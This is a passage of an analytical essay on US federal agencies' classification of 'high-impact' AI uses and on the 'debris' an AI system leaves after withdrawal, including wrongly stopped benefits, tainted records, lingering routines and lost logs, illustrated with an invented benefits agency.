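Health and Human Services had labeled only two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact, so it had little left to relabel, and neither use was in operation, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. The share was 23% at Homeland Security and 59% at Veterans Affairs. Departments do different work, so no single percentage is correct for all of them, but OMB presumes that many uses affecting health and safety are high-impact, and a health department should have quite a few.

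In 2024, Health and Human Services gave four AI uses a label equivalent to "high-impact" under the previous rules. One of them helps staff process reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. According to the 2024 entry, the AI would recommend which reports to read first. In a very similar entry for 2025, the department mentioned only extracting information and checking that forms are complete, and it determined that this use was not high-impact.

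If the department removed the recommendations, the system is less powerful and a lower label may be right. But if staff still use the output to decide which report to open first, the risk to a child whose report is opened last has not changed. Even extraction can do harm if it omits a sentence that should have caused alarm, much as Copilot garbled the British social worker's assessment.

A memorandum from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, provides a better test for such cases. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, the office generally regards AI in hiring as not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying evidence before adopting the AI's output. If officials approve the output without that review, the hiring agency must treat the use as high-impact.

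This makes the label depend on what officials do. At the hypothetical benefits agency, officials with an hour per file catch most false alarms, so the agency could plausibly claim that they review the evidence independently. When they have only ten minutes, they miss most false alarms, which suggests that they mainly follow the flags. The agency would have to raise its label when it cut the review time. Few managers would volunteer to do that, so someone else should check the label.

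The IRS's AI policy assigns the task of reviewing decisions that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, and the power to override them. This check would be stronger if agencies also had to publish their reasons and keep the earlier entry visible. An agency can properly relabel a use instead of stopping it if the old label was a mistake or the use has really changed. Otherwise, the official who signs the downgrade should be as accountable for it as if she had granted a waiver, because the effect on the public is the same.

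### What remains after a system is switched off

Even a real stop does not return an agency to where it was before. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, gives this name to the institutional, social and technical remains of an AI system that still influence an organisation after the system has gone. He distinguishes six kinds:

- legitimacy debris, such as lasting public distrust
- accountability debris, when nobody takes responsibility for repairing the harm
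- capability debris, when staff have lost the skill to do the work themselves
- data debris, when the system's labels stay in the records
- procedural debris, when the work is still organised around the system's output
- equity debris, when particular people continue to suffer from past decisions

Frimpong's paper is conceptual and illustrated with two cases. One is Amazon's abandoned experimental recruiting tool, which penalised women's CVs. Frimpong acknowledges that no independent account shows how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring, so its lasting influence there is an inference. The other is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the harm to families is well documented but came largely from a harsh repayment rule rather than the algorithm. The six kinds are therefore a useful list of things to look for, but the paper does not show how often they occur.

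Suppose officials at the invented benefits agency had ten minutes per file for a year, and the agency then terminated the model. It would still owe money to the 2,800 people whose payments it wrongly stopped that year, some of whom may have gone into debt or lost their homes. The agency made those decisions, so its chief executive should be accountable to the claimants and a tribunal for reopening them, and the agency should contact the claimants without waiting for them to appeal.

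The agency's records can also carry old mistakes into a new model. The database lists all 3,800 payments that officials stopped as "confirmed errors", although 2,800 of those claims were correct. If the agency trains a new model on these records next year, nearly three-quarters of its examples of wrongly paid claims will be false. The new model could learn to flag the same people, even if its developers have never heard of the old one.

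Deleting the flags from the agency's own database does not remove any copies it shared with the tax office or the housing department. The director of fraud and error should be accountable for finding out who received the data and telling them it was wrong. Each recipient must then be accountable for what it does with its copy, because the benefits agency can't correct another department's files.

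Routines can also continue after a system is withdrawn. After two years of seeing mostly self-employed people among the flagged claims, officials may keep opening those files first, and a checklist may still include a question about whether a claim is "high risk" although no system calculates the risk any more. Frimpong suggests comparing written procedures from before and after the withdrawal. That would reveal the outdated question but probably not the officials' habit, so the auditor should also look at whose files officials choose. Their managers should answer for the result.

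An agency that loses a system's records can't find the decisions it needs to correct. If the supplier deletes the logs when the contract ends, nobody may be able to tell which claimants the model flagged or which version was running at the time. The director should secure the logs before the agency turns the system off, and the contract should require the supplier to hand them over in a readable form.

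American records rules allow some of these losses. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which FedScoop reported on in August 2026, explains that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt, an output or an audit trail counts as a record depends partly on whether the agency relies on it to make a decision. Agencies may destroy some "intermediary" records once they have created the next record in the process.

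Destroying intermediary records is sensible when they are drafts of a press release. It is riskier when an agency classifies an AI summary of a claimant's file as intermediary and destroys it once an official has written the decision. The claimant might later learn that the summaries were unreliable and have no way to show that hers was wrong. Agencies should therefore keep whatever an official saw before making a decision about a person for at least as long as that person can challenge the decision.

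Old risk scores are sensitive and can mislead whoever reads them, so an agency should not keep them indefinitely. It can move them to an archive that caseworkers cannot open, use them to find and correct past decisions, and delete them when the period for appeals and audits ends.

The table adapts Frimpong's questions to the invented agency.

| What remains | Question for the auditor | Who must answer |
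|---|---|---|
| Wrongly stopped payments | Is anyone still losing money because of an old flag? | The chief executive |
| Labels in the agency's files and in copies elsewhere | Do current records or new models still contain the old model's output? | The director of fraud and error, and each body that received a copy |
| Old routines | Do officials still work as if the scores existed? | The officials' managers |
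| Lost skills | Could staff decide these claims competently today without the model? | The chief executive |
| Missing logs | Can the agency identify every claim that the model affected? | The director, and the supplier under its contract |
| Unfinished repairs | Can the agency name the person in charge of them today? | The minister, if it cannot |

Frimpong also proposes a 13-step protocol for withdrawing a system. It begins with a signed decision that gives the reason for the withdrawal. The organisation then preserves the system's outputs and logs, reviews incidents, checks its data, procedures and skills, and gives people a way to challenge past decisions. A later step makes a named officer responsible for the remaining risks, and the last steps cover repairs, public communication and lessons for future purchases.

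Nobody has yet shown that the protocol works, and it appoints the named officer too late. Somebody has to preserve the logs on the first day, when the temptation to get rid of them may be greatest, so an agency should appoint the officer before it switches the system off, and preferably before the system goes into use. The officer should not be the person who chose the system, because the officer may have to report that the choice was a mistake.

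Frimpong recognises that organisations have good reason to resist the protocol, because they would have to produce the evidence most likely to be used against them. He expects it to spread only if regulators or large buyers require it, and he recommends some legal protection, like that in aviation, for organisations that disclose failures in good faith.

Such protection should have limits for public bodies. An official should not lose her job for reporting that a model wrongly stopped 2,800 payments, but the agency should still have to repay the claimants. Otherwise, the state would encourage candour at the expense of the people it harmed.
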